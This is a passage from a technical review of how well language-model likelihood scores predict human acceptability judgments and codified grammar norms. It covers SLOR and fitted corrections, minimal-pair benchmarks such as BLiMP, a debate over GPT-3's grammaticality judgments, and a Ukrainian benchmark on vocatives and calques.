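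A model that looks back only a word or two can catch errors that show up within a short sequence of words, but it misses others. Clark, Giorgolo and Lappin (2013), in *Statistical Representation of Grammaticality Judgements*, had already shown this with English passives. "A horrible death was died by John" contains the sequence "death was died", which a three-word model finds very improbable. "Two hundred people were held by the theater" is odd because of how "held" relates to "theater", but every three-word sequence in it is ordinary. Their scores separated normal passives from passives like the first example with up to 85.1% accuracy, but accuracy was only about 60% for verbs like "held". Perfect accuracy was impossible for those verbs because many of their test passives were acceptable.

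### A dispute over materials and measures

Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, objected to both the sentences and the measure of success. Round-trip translation produces many errors, but not necessarily the ones syntacticians use to test their theories, and it does not isolate one error at a time. Correlation with graded ratings can test a probabilistic model but not a traditional grammar, because a traditional grammar only sorts sentences into good and bad, and its supporters attribute finer differences in ratings to memory, meaning and other influences.

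They tested a three-word model and a recurrent network, both with SLOR, on 300 sentence types from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 230 from Adger's textbook. The network's correlations with mean ratings were 0.36 and 0.55. A third set contained all 120 orders of the words in "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Every order has the same words and the same length, so SLOR and raw likelihood rank them identically. The network's correlation was 0.44. (People preferred three of the other orders to Chomsky's, among them "green colorless ideas sleep furiously".)

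Sprouse and colleagues then reduced the models' scores to two categories, placing the boundary wherever it gave the best correlation with the ratings. The network's correlation was 0.40 for the journal sentences and 0.51 for the textbook sentences, compared with 0.78 and 0.87 for the linguists' labels of good or bad. When the researchers compared related sentences instead of evaluating each one separately, the models missed between 12% and 35% of the contrasts that speakers had confirmed.

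In their reply, *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars*, Lappin and Lau point out that the linguists' labels are human judgments, not a grammar. Correlating them with other people's ratings therefore measures agreement between humans, and nobody has built rules that would produce the labels for new sentences. They propose treating the labels' correlation as the best any model could achieve, and dividing by it raises the network's results to 0.56 and 0.58. For the journal sentences, however, they use 0.71 as the labels' correlation, while Sprouse and colleagues print 0.78, which would lower the first result from 0.56 to 0.51.

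The reply is right that the comparison does not test one theory against another, and Sprouse and colleagues themselves call it a little circular. But their result still matters to anyone who wants to use likelihood in place of expert judgment, because a linguist's one-word verdict predicted ordinary speakers' ratings far better than these models' scores did. However, the models were weak even by the standards of 2018. Lappin and Lau add that training on Wikipedia, which Sprouse and colleagues did not try, had generally given better results.

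### Ratings in context

People seldom encounter sentences in isolation. Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020), in *How Furiously Can Colorless Green Ideas Sleep?*, took 50 sentences from Wikipedia, made four damaged versions of each by translating it into another language and back, and collected acceptability ratings from three groups. One group saw only the sentence, one first read the three sentences that came before it in the article, and one first read three sentences from an unrelated article.

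People gave less extreme ratings when they read a passage before the sentence. When the passage was the sentence's real context, ratings of very bad sentences rose by 0.45 points on a four-point scale and ratings of very good ones fell by 0.08. An unrelated passage had a similar effect, which suggests that the extra reading left people with less attention for the sentence. Relevant context also made sentences sound somewhat better in general. But the ranking of the sentences hardly changed, and the average ratings from the three groups had correlations of 0.89 to 0.94.

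Context affected the models more. GPT-2's SLOR scores had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings of isolated sentences, which rose to 0.60 when the model was also given the preceding passage. Part of the gain may come from having any text at all before the sentence. When people and GPT-2 were both given an unrelated passage, the correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.35 when only the people were given one.

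The best result for isolated sentences, 0.70, came from BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. Multiplying BERT's word probabilities gives a score related to likelihood, but not the true probability of a sentence, because the products do not add up to one over all sentences. The test sentences also had no capital letters, which suited the version of BERT trained on lower-case text and may have lowered GPT-2's result.

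SLOR was not always the best correction. GPT-2's correlation for isolated sentences rose from 0.38 to 0.56 with a milder correction for length and none for word frequency:

$$\frac{\log P(s)}{\left((5+n)/6\right)^{0.8}}$$

### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Lau, Armendariz and colleagues describe BERT's result of 0.70 as human-level, because one person's ratings had a correlation of 0.75 with the average of the other people's. The 0.75 is slightly inflated, since they had discarded ratings far from a sentence's average. With all ratings included, it was 0.66, below BERT's result.

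But predicting the average ratings as well as one person does is a modest achievement. An individual's ratings reflect lapses of attention and personal quirks, which averaging largely removes. A model could therefore predict the average better than any one person does and still miss much of what speakers agree on. BERT's correlation of 0.70 accounts for only about half of the variation in the average ratings.

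A stricter ceiling comes from splitting the raters of each sentence into two random groups and comparing the groups' averages. Lau, Armendariz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between such groups. Even this is a little low as a ceiling, because each group contains only half of the raters and a model has to predict the average of them all. If raters' errors are independent and the correlation between the two halves is $h$, a standard formula from the theory of mental tests gives the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach:

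$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{1+h}}$$

For $h = 0.92$ this is 0.98. Disagreement between people therefore explains very little of the distance between BERT and a perfect score.

### Fitting the correction to the model

SLOR applies the same correction to every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced it with a formula that they call MORCELA. If $p$ is the sentence's log-probability, $u$ the log-probability of its tokens taken separately and $\ell$ its length in tokens, the formula is

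$$\text{acceptability} \propto \frac{p - \beta u + \gamma}{\ell}$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$ gives SLOR. A lower $\beta$ means a weaker correction for word frequency, and a positive $\gamma$ favours short sentences, because adding the same amount to every total raises the average of a short sentence more. To find the best values for each model, they fitted a linear regression to human ratings:

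$$\text{rating} \approx w_0 + \frac{w_1 p + w_2 u + w_3}{\ell}, \qquad \beta = -\frac{w_2}{w_1}, \quad \gamma = \frac{w_3}{w_1}$$

The ratings covered 1,450 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*, ranging from "It is silly for one to sing in the shower" to "It seems a cat to be in the tree". To avoid testing the formula on the sentences used to fit it, the researchers divided the data into five parts and predicted the ratings in each part from the other four. They scored the sentences with two families of open-weight models, Pythia and OPT, whose members differ mainly in size.

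The new formula predicted ratings better than SLOR for every model. The largest gain in correlation was 0.17, for the two biggest Pythia models, which closed 46% of the gap between SLOR and the agreement between two random groups of raters (0.86).

| Model | Parameters | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 0.892 | 8.2 | 0.375 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.830 | 9.8 | 0.569 |
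| Pythia | 1 billion | 0.699 | 11.6 | 0.645 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.645 | 11.6 | 0.664 |
| OPT | 30 billion | 0.611 | 14.2 | 0.653 |

Likelihoods from larger models needed less correction for word frequency, which Tjuatja and colleagues attribute to those models' better use of context. For example, the name of a chemical compound is rare in general but not in scientific articles, so a model that uses the context will give it a higher probability there. The Pythia models that best predicted rare words in a large sample of text also tended to match the acceptability ratings best.

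The choice of formula can change a study's conclusions about model size. With SLOR, the regression's total squared error is almost the same for the Pythia models with 410 million and 12 billion parameters (677.4 and 677.6), so a researcher would conclude that the extra size did not help. With the fitted formula, the error falls from 525.1 to 498.8, though increasing size above a billion parameters still reduces it only slightly.

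Most of the gain over SLOR comes from $\gamma$. For the largest Pythia model, it adds about 2.3 to the score of a five-token sentence but only 0.6 to that of a twenty-token one. Tjuatja and colleagues take this to mean that dividing by length overcorrects. But people in this dataset may also have preferred shorter sentences, and the regression does not separate the two explanations. Comparing the formula with a regression on length and word frequency alone would show how much of its success comes from the model's probabilities.

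Values fitted to a whole dataset can also be wrong for particular sentences. With natural logarithms and the values for the largest Pythia model, "\*I saw cat" in the invented example scores 3.15 and "I saw a yak" only 2.33. This undoes SLOR's improvement, because the bonus for brevity is very large in a three-word sentence.

The approach requires acceptability ratings, which are expensive to collect. *The Syntactic Acceptability Dataset (Preview)* (2025) gives this cost as the reason large public datasets are lacking. OPT (2022) and Pythia (2023) are also well behind current models, so a correlation of 0.66 doesn't show how well likelihood can predict ratings today.

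### Learners' essays

Language learners' writing contains real errors rather than the artificial ones that translation software produces. Wang, Kelly and Reitter (2019), in *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?*, predicted native speakers' ratings of sentences from English essays by non-native writers. A 4-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous three, reached a correlation of 0.528 with those ratings, and neural models reached 0.527. A combination of misspellings, word order and word similarity reached 0.494. The average native speaker without special training reached only 0.46, which again shows that a single rater is easy to beat.

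The 4-gram model succeeded partly because of a separate count of misspellings, so the tie does not show that three words of context are all a model needs. Lau and colleagues saw a similar benefit on essays from an English test, where adding spelling information to a regression that combined several models' scores improved its result from 0.604 to 0.623. Many errors in such essays are probably local, so a short context is enough to detect them, and a better model's advantage hardly shows.

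### What raters are asked

The response format made little difference to average ratings, but what speakers are asked can matter more. Lau and colleagues asked about naturalness, so their correlations are evidence about acceptability, not about codified norms. A linguist's blog post, *degrees of grammaticality* (2015), argues that speakers agree almost perfectly on which of two sentences is better, but that the results are less clear when they rate sentences one at a time. The textbook examples support this, since many sentences that speakers preferred to their ungrammatical partners still had lower ratings than ungrammatical sentences from other pairs.

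In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 native English speakers about probability directly. For each pair of eight-word sentences, participants chose the one they would be "more likely to encounter in the world". When the pairs were drawn at random from Reddit, nine models predicted the answers about equally well, and even a model that used only the previous word as context did fairly well. The researchers then searched for pairs on which two models disagreed, and these revealed clear differences in how well the models predicted the answers. GPT-2 did best overall, but it agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

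One such pair was "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". GPT-2 gave the second a much higher log-probability (−32.26, against −50.72), but all ten people who saw the pair chose the first. Both sentences are grammatical, so a grammatical error does not explain the disagreement. Vernon Roche is a character in a series of video games, and a reader who has never heard of him can only guess how often people mention him. People were asked about frequency in the world, but their answers also depend on what each of them has read and what seems plausible.

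The researchers also found less excusable failures by replacing words in sentences one at a time, keeping the probability high for one model while lowering it for another. GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people again preferred the second sentence. When people chose between a natural sentence and an altered version that a model rated at least as probable, they usually chose the natural one, so every model did worse than chance at predicting their choices. These results show that a search for high-scoring sentences can find ones that no speaker would accept, but not how often such mistakes occur in ordinary text, because the search deliberately selected sentences that a model overrated.

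## Choosing between paired sentences and classifying single ones

The same scores can look excellent or poor depending on which sentences a researcher compares. The table gives invented log-probabilities for four of Marvin and Linzen's minimal pairs.

| Grammatical sentence | Score | Ungrammatical sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators embarrassed themselves | −20 | \*The senators embarrassed herself | −23 |
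| The bankers knew the officer smiles | −26 | \*The bankers knew the officer smile | −29 |
| The farmer near the parents smiles | −32 | \*The farmer near the parents smile | −35 |
| The officers that love the skater smile | −38 | \*The officers that love the skater smiles | −41 |

The grammatical sentence has the higher score in every pair, so accuracy on pairs is 100%. But suppose the researcher pools all eight sentences and compares each grammatical one with each ungrammatical one. The grammatical sentence scores higher in only 10 of these 16 comparisons, which gives an AUC of 0.625. For $n_+$ grammatical sentences $g$ and $n_-$ ungrammatical sentences $u$, with scores $f$, the general formula is

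$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{g} \sum_{u} \left( \mathbb{1}[f(g) > f(u)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{1}[f(g) = f(u)] \right)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as half a success.

A cutoff score does no better, classifying at most five of the eight sentences correctly wherever the researcher sets it. Each error lowers a sentence's score by only 3 points, while differences in content and length spread the grammatical sentences' scores over 18 points.

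### Pair tests from 2018 to 2026

Marvin and Linzen tested a recurrent network trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia. It gave the higher probability to the correct sentence in 94% of simple pairs such as "The author laughs" and "\*The author laugh". Its accuracy fell to 57% when a phrase such as "near the parents" came between the noun and the verb. When a clause came between them, as in "The farmer that the parents love swims", accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. People asked to choose the more acceptable sentence in each pair scored 96%, 85% and 85%, respectively.

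Their pairs with "ever" suggest that, even within a pair, a sentence's total probability can hide a contrast that a model has learned. A model that used only short word sequences gave "\*Most students have ever lived here" a higher probability than "No students have ever lived here" and made the same mistake in 94% of such pairs, presumably because "most students" is the more common opening. The recurrent network was wrong in 60%. Its word-by-word probabilities suggested that it rated "ever" as more likely after "no", but not by enough to make up for the rarer opening.

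In 2020 Alex Warstadt and colleagues published BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which became the standard test of this kind for English. According to *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026), it has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering 12 grammatical phenomena. A typical pair is "The cats licked themselves" and "\*The cats licked itself".

Wang and colleagues tested six recent open-weight base models on it. The models had 1 to 9 billion parameters and, when scored by length-normalised log-probability, reached accuracies of 75% to 80%. The table shows the range of accuracies across the six models for some of the phenomena, and the AUC when the same sentences are pooled.

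| Phenomenon | Pairs correct | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of pronouns such as "themselves" | 98–99% | 0.65–0.69 |
| Irregular forms | 90–96% | 0.66–0.73 |
| Agreement between "this" or "these" and a noun | 91–93% | 0.63–0.67 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 79–88% | 0.60–0.64 |
| Words such as "ever" | 67–72% | 0.56–0.59 |
| Impossible questions, such as "\*What did she laugh because he said?" | 64–72% | 0.55–0.62 |
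| All 12 phenomena | 75–80% | 0.58–0.62 |

The first row has the sharpest contrast. The models almost never score "\*The cats licked itself" above its grammatical partner, but they still score a random ungrammatical sentence from that category above a random grammatical one about a third of the time.

Size made little difference in this range, since the Llama model with 1 billion parameters did as well as the one with 8 billion. Beating chance is not difficult. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, report that all 25 of their models beat chance on BLiMP, including the smallest, which has only 14 million parameters.

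Results for other languages are less even. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests words like "ever" with 12,866 sentence pairs in 33 languages. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did best, but Llama and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters did no better than small single-language models trained on 100 megabytes of text.

Pair scores also depend on who checks the pairs. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tried three commercial language models as checkers. The checkers flagged few of the pairs whose labels people had rejected. When they flagged pairs whose labels people supported, these tended to be pairs that ten open models also got wrong. Deleting the flagged pairs therefore raises every model's score while leaving most of the doubtful labels in place.

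### Hu and colleagues' experiments

Hu and colleagues proposed that a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar, which predicts this gap between comparing paired sentences and classifying pooled ones. They tested the theory on about 202,000 English and 75,000 Chinese pairs from existing benchmarks, and on about 2,100 pairs that other researchers had collected ratings for. The English sentences came from BLiMP, the hand-written SyntaxGym, and SCaMP, half of which describes implausible situations. The implausible sentences matter because a model can't have learned to prefer the grammatical ones simply by seeing people describe such events.

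The researchers chose two base models for each language. For English they used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and Llama 3, with 70 billion. For Chinese they used a GPT-2 model with 102 million parameters and a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion.

The log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair correlated strongly for every model and in both languages. If one sentence was improbable, its partner usually was too.

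The theory also predicts a weaker correlation when the two sentences differ more in meaning. To measure this difference, Hu and colleagues used a separate model to turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. They sorted the pairs into ten equal groups by the distance between the two embeddings, and the correlation generally fell as the distance grew. This measure is rough because the theory concerns the distance between the good sentence and the nearest correct version of the bad one, and nobody can look up that version for 280,000 pairs.

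The researchers next compared differences in log-probability with differences in people's ratings. The English pairs came from *Linguistic Inquiry* and the Chinese ones from a textbook, *The Syntax of Chinese*. In some of the published pairs, the two sentences had little in common. One pair matched a long sentence about apples that "fell just a short fall to the lower deck" with "\*The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". The researchers therefore dropped the quarter of pairs whose sentences differed most in spelling.

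In both languages, a larger gap in probability went with a larger gap in ratings. In English, the relationship was weaker for pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning, as the theory predicts. In Chinese, it did not clearly weaken. Hu and colleagues suggest that the English pairs vary more in how closely they match, that Chinese speakers may weigh different factors, or that the Chinese embeddings are poor. The small number of Chinese pairs may be enough to explain the difference. There were only 213, so each of the ten groups had at most about 21, and a correlation based on so few can easily be off by 0.2 or more. The Chinese result therefore doesn't confirm the prediction, but it is only weak evidence against it.

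**Pooled sentences.** Finally, they pooled sentences from five English collections, including the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a set of examples from linguistics publications. They calculated the AUC for five scores, in which $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence, $V$ the number of different tokens in the model's vocabulary, and $P_u(s)$ the probability of the sentence's tokens taken separately.

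| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Log-probability | $\log P(s)$ |
| Length-normalised score | $\frac{1}{n}\log P(s)$ |
| Comparison with random tokens | $\log P(s) + n \log V$ |
| Comparison with separate tokens | $\log P(s) - \log P_u(s)$ |
| SLOR | $\frac{1}{n}\left(\log P(s) - \log P_u(s)\right)$ |

The third and fourth scores are Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis explains the data than another. The rival hypothesis is that the tokens are random, with probabilities that are either equal or based on how common each token is.

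No score had an AUC above 0.75 for either model, although both models chose correctly in about 80% of pairs. The length-normalised score and SLOR were consistently the best, probably because the two comparisons with random text favour longer sentences. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the third score adds 10.8 for every token, which is more than most tokens' log probabilities subtract.

None of the five formulas corrects for how commonplace a sentence's message is, which seems to be the largest remaining influence on the scores. Niu and Penn (2020), in *Grammaticality and Language Modelling*, compared its effect with that of grammar. They took 27 grammatical but nonsensical sentences, including Chomsky's, and 36 ordinary sequences from the British National Corpus with the same parts of speech. GPT-2's log-probabilities correlated at about 0.76 with whether a sentence made sense, but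 at only 0.15 to 0.27 with the grammaticality labels in CoLA, depending on the size of the model and the correction for length and word frequency. The difference is large, although the first correlation comes from only 63 items.

### The dispute over 80 sentences

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) started a parallel argument, about whether language models know grammar at all, with *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They asked two versions of GPT-3 and the original ChatGPT whether sentences were "grammatically correct in English", and did not measure probabilities. The test had 80 sentences covering eight phenomena, and half of the sentences were ungrammatical. Each model judged each sentence ten times.

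The models answered correctly 57.2% of the time. They said yes to 74.7% of the questions, so they did fairly well on grammatical sentences and no better than chance on ungrammatical ones. When they were asked the same question ten times, nearly two of the answers, on average, differed from the rest. Eighty native speakers given the same task did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences and far better on the ungrammatical ones, and their accuracy improved with repetition.

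In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied that a model can learn a rule without being able to answer questions about it. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a counterpart that differed only in the feature being tested, then compared the probabilities that each of the two GPT-3 versions assigned to the two sentences. The grammatical sentence had the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs for seven of the eight phenomena.

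The exception was centre embedding, the nesting of clauses that makes it hard to notice the missing verb in "\*The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John". People had also done badly on centre-embedded sentences, with 47.1% accuracy.

The lower the probability GPT-3 assigned to a sentence relative to its counterpart, the fewer people judged it grammatical. The correlations were −0.74 for one version of the model and −0.67 for the other, so differences in probability accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers.

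Hu, Mahowald and colleagues disputed some of the labels as well. The answer key marked "themselves" as an error when it referred to one person, but some participants accepted every such sentence, and many English speakers use the word that way. Participants also accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" in 43% of their answers, though the key marked them as wrong. These disagreements affect any comparison with likelihood, because a model that has learned how people write will score badly against a stricter key.

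They also repeated the original questions as a forced choice between two answers, the format people had been given. The tendency to say yes disappeared in every model except the older GPT-3 version. Both GPT-3 versions still performed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched the answer key better than people did.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that people and models had been held to different standards, because people judged one sentence at a time whereas the models only had to rank two. They therefore looked for the likelihood threshold that best separated good sentences from bad in the data that Hu, Mahowald and colleagues had published. It classified 60% of sentences correctly for one GPT-3 version and 58% for the other, almost the same as the 59% and 56% that the models had achieved by answering questions. The threshold figures are generous,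 because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences it classified.

The three researchers later did the same for 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The best thresholds correctly classified 55% to 61% of sentences, both in the original set of 80 and in BLiMP. The researchers also questioned the forced-choice results. One model had replied with a sentence about meeting "John and Karen" followed by the letter that stood for "correct", and their opponents had counted this as a right answer. The test sentences had been online for some time before GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were tested, so they might have been in those models' training data.

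### Does needing a comparison count against the model?

Probabilities rank matched sentences well but classify single ones badly, and both sides of the debate have published results that show this. The two sides disagree mainly about which result is evidence of grammatical knowledge.

Leivada and her colleagues argue that models differ from people in needing a comparison, since people can reject "\*Apple ate I an" without seeing "I ate an apple". They also suggest that models may succeed on pairs simply because well-formed sentences are more common in the training text. Hu and colleagues reply that a fair test has to suit what it tests, and they cite the researcher Andrew Lampinen's comparison that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. Language models are trained to predict text, so their probabilities have to reflect what people talk about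 as well as how they say it.

This defence is convincing about what the model knows. A person judging whether a sentence is correct can ignore how likely anyone is to say it, but the sentence's probability can't exclude that. Failure to classify single sentences shows that total probability is a poor measure of grammar, but the model may still have learned the grammar. Probes that read a model's internal states separate correct single sentences from incorrect ones better than its probabilities do. The abundance explanation is also incomplete, because few of the test sentences can have occurred word for word in the training text. A model that gives the better sentence in a pair a higher probability must have generalised from other sentences, though this doesn't show how abstract its generalisations are.

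The critics have the stronger case about what a pair test requires, because whoever writes the counterpart has to know where the possible error is and how to correct it, which is most of what judging correctness involves. Accuracy on pairs shows that a model's probabilities agree with an expert who has already located the error, but not that the probabilities could be used to find it without the expert's help.

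Researchers also disagree about what a difference in probability within a pair means. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), by Leivada and colleagues, compares 50 ordinary sentences with several altered versions. Some of these are grammatical but use rarer words, and others describe something odd, such as tears as a source of nourishment. If probability were especially sensitive to grammar, the ungrammatical versions should stand out from the merely rare or strange ones. The title states the conclusion, and Wang and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that probabilities often separate plausible from implausible sentences better than grammatical from ungrammatical ones. This is a good reason not to treat every drop in probability as a sign of an error, but it does not undermine pairs that keep the message constant,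 since a sentence about drinking tears has a different message from one about drinking water.

### Thresholds for a single text

The critics describe the position of someone who has a single text and no alternative version to compare it with. For example, an editor might hope to flag every sentence below a certain score, or a school might hope to accept every essay above one.

How well such a threshold could work follows roughly from the AUC. Suppose that the scores of good and bad sentences have normal distributions with the same spread, and that there are equally many of each. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the best threshold classifies this share of sentences correctly:

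$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

An AUC of 0.61, typical for BLiMP, corresponds to classifying 58% of sentences correctly. This agrees with the 55% to 61% that Leivada and her colleagues found. Hu and colleagues' upper limit of 0.75 corresponds to 68%. Classifying 95% of sentences correctly would require an AUC of 0.99.

The problem is worse in real text because errors are rare. In a set of 1,000 sentences, 50 of them faulty, a threshold that correctly classifies about 68% of both faulty and correct sentences would flag 34 faulty sentences and about 300 correct ones. Only one warning in ten would be justified, and the threshold would miss 16 faulty sentences.

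Plain accuracy can make a threshold look better than it is. Niu and Penn recount that Warstadt and colleagues fitted thresholds to a recurrent network's scores for CoLA, classifying 65.2% of one test set correctly and 71.1% of another. About 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so a program that called every sentence acceptable would do about as well. Researchers have nonetheless cited these figures as a measure of how much grammar a model can learn without labels.

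A threshold that works for one collection may also fail on the next. When Niu and Penn converted CoLA to lower case, which left the grammar unchanged, the larger GPT-2 model's correlation with the labels fell from 0.18 to 0.15. Switching to a model with less than a tenth of the parameters lowered it by about as much. Differences between collections can even reverse the ranking. On a Russian collection of single sentences, four of Wang and colleagues' models had AUCs of 0.44 to 0.47, so the unacceptable sentences tended to score higher than the acceptable ones. A minimum score would have rejected acceptable sentences more often than unacceptable ones.

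Averaging scores over a whole text helps only partly, because it evens out differences between individual sentences but not the effects of subject and style, which affect every sentence. A correct article about an obscure chemical process may score below a careless one about football, however long both are.

Comparisons among similar sentences are more dependable. For matched sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*, Niu and Penn found correlations of 0.47 to 0.57 between GPT-2's log-probabilities and the labels, at least twice as high as the same scores gave for the whole of CoLA. They also had a linguist sort about 2,000 CoLA sentences into small groups, each on one grammatical point. The typical correlation within these groups was 0.63 to 0.71, but it fell to 0.29 to 0.45 in groups of more than four. Part of that drop is a statistical artefact, because the correlation in a group of two is always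 1 or −1 unless the scores are tied.

To use paired comparison on a single text, an editor can write a corrected version of a doubtful sentence and compare the two scores. This removes most of the influence of subject and style, and the threshold for the difference in scores becomes zero because all that matters is which version scores higher. But the editor must already suspect the sentence and know the alternative. A Ukrainian editor can compare «підняти питання» with «порушити питання» only because she has learned from a handbook that the second exists and is preferable.

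## Tests against codified norms

A handbook can forbid a phrase that most newspapers print. Minimal pairs based on such rules are a harder test for likelihood than pairs like "The author laughs" and "\*The author laugh", because the form that breaks the rule may be the more common one. Babarytskyi and colleagues ran such a test on 19 open-weight models, using 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences.

### How the Ukrainian pairs work

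The pairs cover five areas in which models might make mistakes, plus subject–verb agreement as a control. A program generated the agreement pairs by filling sentence frames with inflected words and swapping in a form with the wrong number, gender or case. For the vocative, the researchers put given names into eight frames that address a person. For verb government, they listed verbs that require a different case from their Russian counterparts (for example, Ukrainian «дякувати», "to thank", takes the dative, while the Russian verb takes the accusative). They also listed 46 calques and put each into four sentences. The correct answers for verb government and calques come from the usage handbooks, and the rest come from the 2019 orthography.

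The two co-authors who checked a quarter of the pairs agreed almost perfectly. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when raters never differ, was 0.963. They agreed least on verb government, at 91.7% of pairs. Both rejected the answer key for four pairs, all contrasting «ймовірно» and «вірогідно» ("probably"), because they saw only a difference of nuance. The researchers dropped that group. The high kappa is good evidence that the key contains few mistakes, but weaker evidence of how well other Ukrainians know these rules, since both raters had worked on the study.

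The table gives the share of pairs in which a model ranked the normative sentence above the other, averaged over all 19 models. For the "Asked directly" column, the researchers showed the model both sentences and asked which one was standard.

| Rule | Summed log-probability | Length-normalised score | Asked directly | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement (control) | 0.951 | 0.886 | 0.838 | 300 |
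| Adjective agreement | 0.869 | 0.822 | 0.785 | 300 |
| Numeral and noun | 0.845 | 0.839 | 0.756 | 300 |
| Calques | 0.773 | 0.649 | 0.681 | 184 |
| Verb government | 0.768 | 0.664 | 0.648 | 60 |
| Vocative | 0.153 | 0.323 | 0.325 | 300 |

Likelihood agrees with the norm well above chance on every rule except the vocative, where agreement is far below chance. The 16 multilingual models averaged 0.079 on vocatives, with individual scores from 0.013 to 0.267. No model scored below 0.59 on the other five rules.

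A model's overall accuracy depends heavily on how many vocatives the test contains. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters gave the normative sentence the higher probability in 80% of all pairs and in 94% of pairs that do not involve the vocative.

### Why the vocative fails

The rule that requires «Олеже» in direct address is widely known, not just among editors. The models probably fail because they process text from left to right. At the start of «Олег, зайди» ("Oleh, come in"), nothing yet indicates that the speaker is addressing anyone, and the plain form of a name is far more common than the vocative because people write about Oleh more often than they address him.

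If the plain form is 200 times more probable as a first word, the vocative sentence can get the higher total probability only when the rest of the sentence, a comma and a command, is more than 200 times more probable after «Олеже» than after «Олег». A model that had learned Ukrainian usage perfectly would make that adjustment wherever writers follow the rule, but one trained on little Ukrainian may not, particularly if it was trained on much more Russian, in which the plain form is the normal way to address someone.

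This explanation is untested, and the test sentences may also contribute to the result. All 300 vocative pairs use the same eight frames, so a model that handles a few of those frames badly will do badly on the whole category.

Length explains part of the result, since vocatives tend to have slightly more tokens. Dividing by length raises the multilingual models' accuracy from 7.9% to 22.7%, which is still far below chance. The correction matters most for Lapa-12b-pt, a version of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma further trained on Ukrainian text. Its accuracy on vocative pairs rises from 56.0% with summed log-probability to 95.0% with the length-normalised score. Babarytskyi and colleagues regard the second figure as decisive evidence that the multilingual models have a real deficit, since a measurement artefact would lower every model's accuracy equally.

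The comparison shows that Lapa has learned something the multilingual models have not, but 95.0% probably overstates how much. A rare word such as «Олеже» tends to split into several tokens, and the later ones are easy to predict from the first. This can raise the average likelihood per token even when the total likelihood is lower.

Length normalisation does not improve the results for any other rule either. It lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points on calques, 10 on verb government, and more than 6 even on the control, so the vocative results alone cannot justify using it as a general correction. Lapa's probabilities barely favour the vocative by the summed score, which reflects usage more directly.

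### When the proscribed form is the usual one

The average for calques, 0.773, combines many easy items with a few very hard ones. The median item scored 0.888, and for five items, all 19 models were right in every sentence. Only seven of the 46 items scored below 0.5.

| Normative form | Proscribed form | Multilingual models | Ukrainian-adapted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| гаразд ("all right") | ладно | 0.09 | 0.75 |
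| порушити питання ("raise a question") | підняти питання | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| перепрошую ("excuse me") | вибачаюсь | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| бувай ("bye") | пока | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| брати до уваги ("take into account") | приймати до уваги | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| наводити приклад ("give an example") | приводити приклад | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| складати іспит ("take an exam") | здавати іспит | 0.41 | 0.92 |

Disguised calques and obvious Russian words were almost equally hard, at 0.778 and 0.761 respectively, although Babarytskyi and colleagues had expected the disguised calques to be harder. The disguised calque «підняти питання» consists of ordinary Ukrainian words, while «пока» is the Russian for "bye". According to the researchers, most speakers use the proscribed form in all seven hard items. A model that predicts usage accurately will then give the proscribed sentence the higher probability, as the log-odds calculation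 for an ideal predictor implies.

This is the most convincing explanation available, but the researchers don't report how often each competing form appears in a corpus. Those counts would allow a stricter test. If «підняти питання» is five times as common as «порушити питання» in comparable text, an accurate model should make it about five times as probable in a neutral sentence, and a much larger gap would need another explanation.

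### What more Ukrainian text repairs

Two of the adapted models can be compared with the models they were adapted from. MamayLM is based on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and Lapa on the 12-billion-parameter version. The researchers ran each adapted model and its original in the same numerical format and scored the same pairs using summed log-probabilities.

| Rule | Gemma 3 4B | MamayLM | Gemma 3 12B | Lapa |
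|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
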